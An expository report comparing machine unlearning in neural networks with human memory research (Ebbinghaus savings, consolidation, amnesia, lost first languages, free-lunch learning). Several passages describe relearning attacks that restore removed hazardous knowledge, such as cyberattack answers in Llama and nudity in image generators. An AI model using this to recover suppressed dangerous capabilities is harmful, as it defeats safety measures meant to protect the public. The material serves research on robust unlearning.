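# Why removed behaviours return after machine unlearning: a comparison with memory consolidation, reconsolidation and ECT amnesia

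## Unlearning, memory consolidation and the question they share

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained neural network behave as if it had never learned certain data, knowledge or behaviours. The removed material often returns. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a standard unlearning method to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the removed material, and its accuracy on the remaining fifth reached 54.6%.

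Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for more than a century. A memory can vanish after a brain injury or a drug and later return, and it is hard to tell whether it had been erased or had only become inaccessible. The same uncertainty applies to neural networks, but experiments on them are cheaper and every weight can be inspected.

### Weights, training and unlearning

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. Language models are trained this way in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text teaches the model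 to predict the next word fragment and gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller and more selective collection. Both stages change the same weights, and a single weight helps store many facts.

In unlearning, the forget set is the data whose influence should go, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The obvious solution is to discard the network and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard for judging unlearning, but for a large language model the cost is usually prohibitive, so researchers modify the network they already have. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual formal definition. Write $A(D)$ for the weights that training procedure $A$ produces from dataset $D$, $S$ for the forget set and $U$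 for the unlearning procedure. Then for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The definition compares probabilities because two training runs with different random seeds end in different weights. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether a network had unlearned the forget set or had never seen it. This is a demand on weights, and much stricter than a demand on answers.

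Practical methods for language models aim at something easier. Three families recur in the experiments, usually with an added term that protects performance on the retain set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $x$. Ordinary training minimises the negative of this quantity. With the sign flipped, each step makes the forget-set text less likely. The quantity has no lower limit, so the pressure continues long after the text has become improbable, at a growing cost to whatever else those weights support.

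Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adapts a technique in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse ones and puts the forget set in their place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original network, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The gradient of NPO equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely than it was for the original network, which weakens the updates.

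Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It minimises $\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2$ over the word fragments $t$ of the forget set, where $h(t)$ is the activation, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a scale. This pushes the activations for text on the forbidden subject towards a meaningless point. RMU produced the cyberattack result above, but it also impaired general knowledge, lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of such knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%.

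None of these losses measures what remains in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular texts, but Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which that probability moved to paraphrases containing the same knowledge. Suppressing a behaviour while leaving its trace in the weights can satisfy all three losses as well as removing the trace can. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beats gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on a benchmark of facts about invented authors, but its unlearning also weakens when the model trains on the forget set again for a single pass. Because this retraining supplies the removed content again, the test alone cannot show whether a trace survived or the model learned the content anew.

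### Two goals under one name

Whether a return counts as a failure depends on what unlearning was supposed to achieve. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word covers two problems. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set $S$. Its reference is the model retrained without those examples, $A(D\setminus S)$. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Its reference is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any instance of the concept, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every such instance in the training data $D$.

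Untraining and unlearning can call for opposite actions. Suppose a training set contains thousands of ordinary cat pictures, and the forget set holds ten of them. A model retrained without the ten still recognises them as cats, because it has learned about cats from the rest. Perfect untraining therefore leaves the network nearly unchanged, while unlearning the concept requires a large change. If the forget set instead holds one cat picture mislabelled "chair", a model that never saw it would not call that cat a chair, so untraining must change how the network labels the picture. Requests to delete personal data are untraining problems. Removing dangerous knowledge or a harmful habit is an unlearning problem in the narrower sense, since nobody can list every instance.

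This complicates the evidence on relearning. A network that has perfectly unlearned ten cat pictures will still label them correctly, so correct labels don't show that unlearning failed. For dangerous knowledge, the proper reference is a model never trained on the subject, and for large language models such a model almost never exists. Triantafillou and colleagues add that researchers often lack the original training data, and that the forget set may not have been part of it. Many experiments therefore show that a removed behaviour returned, but not how quickly a network that had never been trained on it would have learned it.

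### Traces, consolidation and amnesia

Neuroscientists call the lasting change that an experience leaves in the brain a memory trace, or engram. The German zoologist Richard Semon proposed in 1904 that experience alters particular neurons and that reactivating them brings the memory back, as Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan recount in *United states of amnesia* (2018). Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, apply the idea to neural networks. For a classifier that knows ten kinds of object, the trace of "cat" is the part of the weights that has no effect on other pictures, reproduces the network's internal response to cats, lets an untrained network recognise cats when added to it, and removes that ability when subtracted from the trained network. These criteria don't cover relearning, so a network could pass the subtraction test and still relearn to recognise cats suspiciously fast.

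A new memory trace is fragile, and consolidation stabilises it. *Memory Consolidation* (Squire, Genzel and colleagues, 2015) describes two processes of that name. Synaptic consolidation takes hours and fixes changes at the connections between neurons, partly by making new proteins. Systems consolidation takes far longer, up to years, and reorganises memory across brain regions. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records an experience quickly and then guides slow changes in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, until the cortex can support the memory without it. The cortex encodes some of the information from the start and the links among its regions grow, so the memory is not simply moved from one place to another. The argument for having both a fast and a slow learning system came partly from simulated networks. In 1995, James McClelland and his colleagues found that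 making such networks learn new, inconsistent information rapidly disrupted what they had already learned. Learning gradually, with old and new material interleaved, avoided this disruption.

Much of the evidence comes from retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before an injury. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot observed in 1881 that recent memories are more vulnerable than old ones. Squire and colleagues cite a study in which six patients with damage confined to the hippocampus answered questions about 250 news events spanning fifty years. Their memory loss reached back only a few years before their amnesia began. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) reviews two alternatives to the view that old memories become independent of the hippocampus. In multiple trace theory, the hippocampus continues to supply detail, and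 in indexing theory, a small group of its neurons keeps a pointer to the pattern in the cortex.

Amnesia can result from a failure of storage, which leaves nothing to recall, or a failure of access, in which the trace is intact but no longer responds to its usual cues. Amnesia alone does not show which has occurred. Ribot recognised both possibilities and wrote, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses."

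de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004), in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, designed an experiment to decide between them in one case. They trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water and then destroyed part of the hippocampus in some animals, nearly all of it in others, and none in a control group. Two weeks after training, the rats with partial damage searched at random. At the end of that test the platform rose, for half of them in its old place and for half in the opposite quarter of the pool. An hour later the partly damaged rats searched in the old place, and did so equally whichever platform they had met. Fresh learning cannot explain this, because a platform in the wrong place teaches the wrong answer, and the control rats did shift towards it. In an unfamiliar pool, moreover, the partly damaged rats learned nothing from one such trial. Rats with near-complete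 damage showed no recovery. The authors concluded that the original failure was at least partly one of retrieval.

Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan describe another case in which a lost memory was recovered. Mice that received a protein-synthesis blocker just after a frightening experience later showed no fear of the place where it had happened, but froze when researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning. *Rehebbilitating Memory* disputes the reason for the amnesia, pointing out that a second dose of the drug can also restore the memory, as if the animal had stored it in a drugged state. Under either explanation, the memory had survived. Ordinary forgetting may differ, as *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* favours the explanation that stored memories decay.

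### The hypothesis and its predictions

This report examines the hypothesis that unlearning acts mainly on the parts of a network that change quickly, while slower-changing, more distributed parts keep a trace of the removed behaviour and help it return.

Other papers have also compared unlearning with human memory. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took image generators that had unlearned a concept and fine-tuned a small add-on using a few pictures of it. After an unlearning method called ESD, the fine-tuning raised detections of nudity from 20% to 68% of the original model's level. After another method, MACE, it raised them only from 9% to 25%. Polowczyk and colleagues call quickly reversible forgetting "short-term forgetting" and suspect that it merely masks the concept. With two other methods, detections stayed at 7% or below, but those methods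 had also severely degraded unrelated images, so slow recovery may sometimes be a sign of general damage. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens unlearning to experiments in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling something. Such practice makes the memory less accessible, so the experiments are a precedent for suppressing a memory but only a weak one for removing it.

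The analogy has an obvious gap, because a brain injury is local, whereas gradient descent can reach every weight at once. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* attributes the rarity of pure retrograde amnesia to the spread of each memory over a vast number of cortical synapses, more than any single lesion can reach. In a network, spreading a memory across many weights does not by itself protect it. The network version of the hypothesis also requires that unlearning move the weights a long way in some directions and hardly at all in others. Synapse models with several built-in timescales make a related idea precise. Xiao and colleagues found a similar unevenness in Llama's activations, where gradient ascent mostly altered the few directions along which activations vary most and left the many minor directions nearly untouched.

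Three predictions follow.

1. A network relearns removed content faster than it first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings. The fair comparison is with a retrained model, because a network that already knows a good deal of chemistry will pick up one more chemical fact quickly whether or not it holds a trace of it.

2. Removed content can return without anyone teaching it again. The cyberattack questions behaved this way, as did the rats that met the platform in the wrong place. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a useful gradation of tests: hints in the prompt with no training at all, retraining on data like the forget set, and retraining on a different but related dataset. The effect is not universal. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five removed topics for 1,000 steps brought back only 9 of 60 answers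 on the other three.

3. Long-established content resists removal better than recent content. This carries Ribot's observation over to networks, and it has the shakiest support in people. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, reanalysed decade-by-decade data from patients whose amnesia had a sudden onset and found that 68% did not fit the standard pattern. The cases that did fit tended to involve the hippocampus and temporal lobes. Age is also hard to separate from repetition, since an old memory has usually had more rehearsal and a fact from pretraining has often appeared in many documents.

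Three rival explanations for why removed behaviours return do not require a slow store. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes that relearning works through sentence patterns that the new training text shares with the removed text. Unlearning may instead have changed only the dominant directions, and Xiao and colleagues found that training on related text easily reverses such changes. Finally, a capable network may infer the removed content from the information it retains.

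## How a hidden memory is measured by the speed of relearning

If unlearning leaves a trace of the removed content in a network, the network should relearn that content faster than one that never learned it. Psychologists have used this test for hidden memories in people since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus's *Memory* reported how long he took to learn and relearn lists of nonsense syllables.

### Ebbinghaus's savings method

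Ebbinghaus read through series of thirteen syllables until he could recite each one twice without error. After an interval of between twenty minutes and a month he relearned them to the same standard. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write the savings after a delay $t$ as

$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the time that the first learning took and $L_t$ the time for relearning. If a list takes 1,000 seconds to learn and 700 to relearn, the savings are 30%. Ebbinghaus himself made a small correction. His times included the final recitations, about 85 seconds for a batch of eight series, and because reciting is not learning he subtracted them from the denominator. With the same two times he would have reported 300/915, or 33%.

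Ebbinghaus tested only himself. Across 163 tests, relearning a list saved him 58% of the original learning time after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day and about a fifth after a month. The savings shrank quickly at first, then so slowly that he expected the effect of the first learning to vanish only after an indefinitely long time. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from an experiment in which Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists of nonsense syllables.

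Recall requires a memory trace to reach a threshold strength, so savings in relearning time can reveal a trace that is too weak to recall. Suppose that reciting a list requires a trace of strength 100 and that each second of study adds 0.1, so that the first learning takes 1,000 seconds. If the strength later falls to 30, recall fails, as it would at zero. But relearning has to add only 70, which takes 700 seconds. The 30% savings equal the fraction of the trace that survived.

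Murre and Chessa prove that this holds for any course of forgetting. Let $\nu$ be the strength gained per second of study and $f(t)$ the fraction that survives a delay $t$. Relearning has to make up the difference, so

$$\nu L=\nu L f(t)+\nu L_t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad Q(t)=f(t).$$

The result holds for any initial memory strength and any standard for recall, provided that strength grows in proportion to study time. This seems to have been roughly true of Ebbinghaus. In another experiment, he read a batch of lists 32 times on one day and needed 863 seconds to finish learning them the next day. The formula predicts about 836 seconds.

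Recognition is usually easier than recall, but a memory trace can be too weak even for recognition. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, taught 35 students twenty number-noun pairs and tested them two to four weeks later. Students could neither recall some pairs nor match them up from a sheet listing all the numbers and nouns. The experimenters left about half of these forgotten pairs as they were and shuffled the rest into new pairs. After seeing each pair once more, the students recalled 38.3% of the old ones and 25.3% of the new ones. The numbers and nouns were equally familiar in both groups, so the advantage must have come from the pairing. A remnant of an old pairing may also have interfered with learning its shuffled replacement, but that would also be evidence of a trace.

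Two old objections to the method also apply to networks. First, people get better at learning lists in general, so they may learn a list faster the second time without any memory of that list. Ebbinghaus guarded against this by practising for a long time before he began recording results. Second, the sizes of two savings can't be compared if learning isn't linear. Networks seldom learn linearly, so we can't tell from a saving of 14% in one experiment and 18% in another which trace was larger.

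### Four sources of a fast return

A network can regain a removed fact quickly for four reasons, and a surviving trace of the fact is only one of them. The network may infer the fact from what it retains; for example, it might infer a missing reaction from general chemistry. The retraining may teach the fact from scratch, which takes little time when the fact is short. Or the network may retain the related material, such as the names, the possible answers and the form of the question, and need to learn only the link between them.

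The simplest relearning test counts the training steps until the removed answers return, but it does not separate the four sources. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, listed its weaknesses. Its training data restate the facts, so the test may reteach them. The count is also hard to interpret without the same count for a retrained model, and retraining a large language model costs too much. The test can also miss an intact trace, because some unlearning methods deliberately slow fine-tuning and so could slow relearning too.

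### Retraining on a part of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger therefore tested the model on facts that were left out of the retraining. They unlearned a set of facts, none of which could be guessed from the others, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any tested answer that returned must have come from the weights, because the model could not have learned or inferred it from the retraining.

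Their underlying definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only makes sense for facts of this arbitrary kind, since anyone with a rough idea of the organisation could rule out the Middle Ages.

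Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, another of Meta's open models. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about biological and cyber weapons. Deeb and Roger discarded weapons questions that were near-duplicates or tested a skill, which left 785 of 3,260. In each set, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They compared RMU, gradient ascent with an added term for the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a model could not appear to have forgotten the facts just because it had stopped producing certain sentences.

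The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing. On the historical dates, retraining could still bring back answers after RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce even retained knowledge to the level of guessing.

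The retraining never states the tested facts, so it cannot teach them directly. The design rules out inference only to the extent that the tested facts are independent of those used in retraining. Deeb and Roger could be sure of this independence for randomly generated birthdays, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored only 31.2% after the same retraining. That control also limits how much familiarity with the question format can explain. For the weapons questions, independence depends on Deeb and Roger's filtering.

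Poor recovery is harder to interpret than good recovery. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden, and the test would wrongly suggest that they had been removed. This matters for newer methods that resist recovery through retraining, such as the one in *Unlearning That Lasts*. The test also does not work for a skill like programming, which nobody can divide into independent parts.

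### Two networks with the same behaviour and different pasts

Small networks make it practical to train the comparison model that Deeb and Roger found too expensive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 100 million weights, about an eightieth of the size of Llama 3 8B. They trained one on a billion tokens, or word fragments, of English and a billion of Korean. They trained another, the retrained model, which they call the oracle, on only the English.

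They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and oracle, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so their outputs nearly matched those of the oracle, which had never learned Korean.

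Lee and colleagues next trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student with the old weights learned Korean rapidly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened when the retained skill was addition and subtraction and the removed one was multiplication and division. Both results held at every learning rate tested.

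This is the clearest evidence so far that a network can behave as if it had never learned something and still keep a trace of it. All three networks received the same lessons, so new teaching cannot explain the difference in relearning speed. Inference from retained knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because all three gave nearly the same answers before the lessons. The result was the same in the arithmetic version, where the oracle received extra English text in place of the multiplication and division. This is evidence against the possibility that the bilingual model had simply become a better learner in general by reading twice as much text. The student that began from random weights relearned slowly, which has suggested removing knowledge by unlearning first and then training a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs.

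The experiment does not control for familiarity with Korean. The student with the old weights had been trained on a billion tokens of Korean and may have kept the letters, the common words and some grammar. These count as part of the trace when the thing learned is a skill such as reading Korean. But a test of whether a single fact leaves a trace has to hold this background knowledge constant.

### Savings for a single fact

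Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a test from 576 invented facts, which he taught to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One fact is that the element of an entity called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact had three possible histories:

- In the Learned history, the model read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- In the Control history, it read about Myrorak's registry code, and it read that zoridium is the element of something else. It met the name and the answer equally often but never together.
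- In the Wrong history, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated the facts between runs so that each fact appeared in every history and an unusually easy one could not favour a particular history. All the models then trained on about 3,000 further facts without rehearsing the old ones, which made the models forget them. After 100 steps of this training, he retaught each old fact separately with two new sentences. He had set aside 192 of the facts for the final measurements and used the others to settle the procedure.

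The measure starts from the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right answer among eight possible ones. Its log-odds are $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in units called nats. For a fact with history $h$, the gain after $u$ steps of relearning is $g^h(u)=\ell^h(u)-\ell^h(0)$. Zhou averaged the gain over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and subtracted one history from the other:

$$S=\operatorname{mean}\left(\bar g^{\,\text{Learned}}-\bar g^{\,\text{Control}}\right).$$

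$S$ is a difference in differences, the learned fact's gain minus its control's gain. If a learned fact rises from −1.0 to 0.5 and its control from −1.4 to −0.08, the gains are 1.5 and 1.32, and $S$ is 0.18. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes the learned fact's head start of 0.4.

The measured difference between the Learned and Control histories was 0.177 nats, and it was clearly above zero in each of three runs with different random seeds. This means the odds of the right answer grew about 1.19 times as much after the Learned history as after the Control one. Practice at answering the question did not seem to matter, since the Wrong history had given the model the same practice and showed no advantage over Control (a difference of −0.002 nats). However, the wrong answer may also have interfered with learning the right one, which could have cancelled out a benefit from practice.

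Zhou also converted the advantage into training steps. Facts new to the model took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 steps to reach a probability of 90%. A learned fact reached that level about 0.69 steps sooner than its control, which is roughly 18% of the steps needed to learn a fact from scratch. The conversion is approximate because it interpolates between measurements at two and four steps, and because the new facts were a separate set that Zhou could not match one by one with the others.

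Simpler tests can mislead when the numbers are this small. Someone who saw a forgotten fact return after three steps would probably conclude that the model had remembered it all along, unless they knew that a fact it had never seen takes about four. In this experiment, most of the speed came from how easy such facts are to teach, and the trace saved only a fraction of a step.

The main weakness is that the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the learned facts still led their controls by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the size of the savings. Subtracting the starting levels removes this lead from the result, but facts that start higher might also improve faster. Zhou checked for this by estimating the savings for facts with no measured lead, and by comparing learned and control facts that started at the same level. The savings remained in both analyses, but both extrapolate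 where few learned and control facts overlap, and he claims only that the savings remain after adjusting for the behaviour he could measure. When he tried to force complete forgetting, the lead shrank to 0.09 nats, but only because the model had stopped working as a language model.

The savings also stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the intervening training, while the lead in ordinary answers first shrank and then partly recovered. Over that range, apparent forgetting predicted the speed of relearning poorly. Of the four experiments, Zhou's best separates the memory of a fact from familiarity with its parts. However, it does not test unlearning directly, because the model forgot the facts by learning other things and not through a deliberate attempt to remove them. It also does not show where in the network the trace lies.

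### A lost first language in networks and people

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for where the hidden memory is stored. They modelled children who are adopted by families abroad at an early age and then lose their first language. Their networks turn recorded speech into text, using an encoder of twelve successive layers to analyse the sound and a decoder to write the words. The researchers trained a network on one language, such as German, and then switched it abruptly to another, such as French.

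Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the network's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%. A decoder that received scrambled sound scored 25.4%, so the German sound was adding almost nothing to the network's predictions. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French. The test of German joined the changed encoder to the old German decoder, so the score would also fall if the encoder still registered German sounds but in a form that the old decoder could not read. Some of the loss may therefore have been a failure of access from the start.

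When the German-first network went back to German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network. Any early change of language might make a network a better learner, so Plantinga and colleagues also trained networks on English first and French second. The German-first network needed 12.8% fewer steps than those. All the networks received the same German training at this stage, so new learning alone cannot explain the difference. The English-first control accounts for general experience with speech and with switching languages, and for much of what English and German share as related languages.

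To locate the trace, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the German-first network and a French-only one, let the joined parts adjust to each other, and repeated the relearning. Swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced the relearning advantage most. These layers come before those that best distinguish phonemes, the sounds that separate one word from another. A simple classifier given the early layers' activations also identified German phonemes better in the German-first network than in the French-only one.

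This is encouraging for the hypothesis of a slow store, but the early layers did not have a lower learning rate. Plantinga and colleagues had also removed the usual late reduction in the learning rate so that it could not preserve early learning. If the early layers were slow to change, they became so through training. Plantinga and colleagues propose that revising an early layer disrupts the later layers that depend on it. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly. Another result fits less well with the idea that long-established learning leaves the strongest trace. In three of four language pairs, the early layers were most similar to those of a single-language network after 5,000 to 6,700 updates of first-language training, and the similarity had begun to decline by 8,400.

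People who lost a first language show comparable savings. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) compared 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea between the ages of three months and nearly six years with 29 matched adults who had grown up with Dutch. The adoptees had no conscious knowledge of Korean, and on a test of Korean childhood words at the end of the study they scored 46%, against 48% for the controls. In the main experiment, both groups spent ten to twelve days learning to tell apart three Korean consonants that all resemble a Dutch *t*. Both started equally badly, but the adoptees improved faster. Korean listeners who rated recordings of their speech also heard a greater improvement in the adoptees' pronunciation, although the training had not covered pronunciation.

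The two groups did equally well with sounds from other languages, so the adoptees were not simply better at hearing differences. More Korean in childhood did not bring a larger benefit either. Adoptees who had left Korea before six months of age gained as much as those who had left after seventeen months, when most children already say words. The networks resemble the adoptees in this respect, and perhaps also in what they retain. Plantinga and colleagues cite work on Korean adoptees in Sweden who had an advantage with Korean sounds but did worse than other Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar.

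Brain scans show a trace even without relearning. *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (Pierce, Klein and colleagues, 2014) studied children who had left China at about thirteen months and had heard only French since. According to Choi and colleagues, these children's brains responded to Chinese tones like the brains of children who spoke both languages, and unlike those of children who had only ever known French. Keeping such a trace need not hinder the new language. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, stronger brain responses to the tones of the first language accompanied stronger responses to the vowels of the adopted one. If the same is true of networks, further training would put no pressure on the network to erase an old trace, because gradient descent changes only what raises the loss.

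The speech networks showed savings even though, unlike a child's brain in the years after adoption, they did not mature. A lasting trace of early learning therefore does not require a biologically timed window, though such a window may still contribute in people. The networks' savings don't show that the human trace lies in an equivalent of layers 1 to 4.

In both people and networks, a hidden memory speeds up the start of relearning, so the advantage disappears once everyone has learned the material. Choi and colleagues mention a study in which adoptees who had taken Korean for about two years heard the sounds no better than their classmates. The advantage Zhou reported in networks was largest after about two steps of relearning and had almost gone by sixteen.

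## Why relearning a part brings back the rest

When Deeb and Roger retrained a language model on four-fifths of the facts they had made it unlearn, it could again answer questions about the other fifth, although the retraining data neither stated nor implied those facts. One explanation is that a network stores each association across many weights and uses each weight for many associations. Disturbing those weights therefore damages many associations together, and training that repairs some of them may repair the others.

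Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported an effect of this kind in 1986. They taught a small network to connect written words with meanings, damaged its connections and retrained it on most of the words. The network also improved on the words they had left out. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) describes a similar result in people. Volunteers learned where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard, forgot part of the layout and then relearned some of the letters. Their memory for the remaining letters improved too. Stone calls the effect free-lunch learning.

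The human evidence is mixed. Stone and Jupp acknowledge in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008) that some studies fail to find the effect. Showing people part of a list they have learned can even make them recall less of the rest, which psychologists call part-set cueing inhibition. In one experiment, words from a learned row were better cues in their original places than elsewhere. The keyboard study also kept each letter in its place, so position may matter in people, but the network models have no equivalent of it.

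### Forgetting by drift

The mathematics is easiest to see in a network with two weights, $\mathbf w=(w_a,w_b)$, whose output for an input $\mathbf x$ is $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$. Suppose it has to learn two items:

- Item 1 has the input $\mathbf x_1=(1,0)$ and the target output 1.
- Item 2 has the input $\mathbf x_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and the target output 1.4.

The pairs of weights that give the right output for item 1 form a line in the plane of possible weights, and those for item 2 form another. The lines cross at $(1,1)$, the only pair that is right for both items. Relearning item 2 moves the weights to the nearest point on item 2's line by adding a multiple of $\mathbf x_2$.

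If the weights drift to $(1.3,1.4)$, the output for item 1 becomes 1.3, a squared error of 0.09, and the output for item 2 becomes 1.9, which is 0.5 too high. Relearning item 2 subtracts $0.5\,\mathbf x_2=(0.3,0.4)$. This returns the weights to $(1,1)$ and restores item 1 perfectly, without any training on it.

Other drifts turn out worse. From $(1.3,0.6)$, relearning item 2 raises the squared error on item 1 from 0.09 to 0.15. But if all directions of drift are equally likely, relearning item 2 helps item 1 in about 61% of them, and it helps on average. It removes the part of the drift that lies along $\mathbf x_2$ and leaves the part at right angles to it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs, then

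$$\frac{\text{expected error on item 1 after relearning item 2}}{\text{expected error on item 1 before}}=1-\cos^2\theta=1-0.6^2=0.64.$$

The expected error falls by 36%. If the inputs were at right angles, $\cos\theta$ would be zero and relearning one item would not change the error on the other.

Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), proved that the effect is a necessary consequence of distributed storage in networks of this type. According to Stone, the probability that relearning helps approaches certainty as the number of weights grows. The benefit depends on how much of the drift the relearned items can correct. If 100 weights drift and the network relearns 50 items with random inputs, it corrects the drift along 50 of 100 independent directions, and the expected error on the other items halves. *Free-Lunch Learning* also reports that the benefit is greatest when inactive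 synapses are removed, which fits this account because fewer directions then remain uncorrected. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, reported that networks can spontaneously recover old associations even when they learn unrelated tasks.

These networks have no slow store and all their weights drift equally, yet forgotten items still return without being retaught. The return of content that wasn't retaught is one of the slow-store hypothesis's three predictions, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis because ordinary distributed storage predicts it too.

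### Forgetting by shrinkage

The result reverses if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero. Halving the weights for two versions of item 1, one with a target of +1 and the other with a target of −1, shows the average effect.

| Target for item 1 | Weights after learning | Weights after halving | Weights after relearning item 2 | Squared error on item 1 before relearning | Squared error on item 1 after relearning |
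|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.92, 1.06) | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| −1 | (−1, 2.5) | (−0.5, 1.25) | (−0.08, 1.81) | 0.25 | 0.846 |

The average error on item 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Halving the weights always leaves the output for item 2 at 0.7, half of its target, so relearning item 2 adds $0.7\,\mathbf x_2$ to the weights. This raises the output for item 1 by 0.42 whatever item 1's target is. The error on item 1 falls if its target is +1 and rises if it is −1, and the rise is larger because errors are squared. After drift, the error on item 2 contained information about the error on item 1 because the same random movement had caused both, but after shrinkage it depends only on item 2's target.

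Stone and Jupp's 2008 theorem extends this to any number of weights, if the network has at least as many weights as items and the items it does not relearn are equally likely to have positive and negative targets. If forgetting multiplies every weight by $r$, relearning some items raises the expected error on the others in proportion to $(1-r)^2$. Stone and Jupp checked this in simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 items. Halving the weights leaves a squared error of 0.25 per item. By their formula, relearning one set then adds about 0.25 per item to the error on the other set, doubling it. As networks grow, relearning some items becomes almost certain to harm the others. In the University of St Andrews' *Forgetting facts*, Jupp says the difference lies "in the manner of forgetting, not in the manner of learning or relearning."

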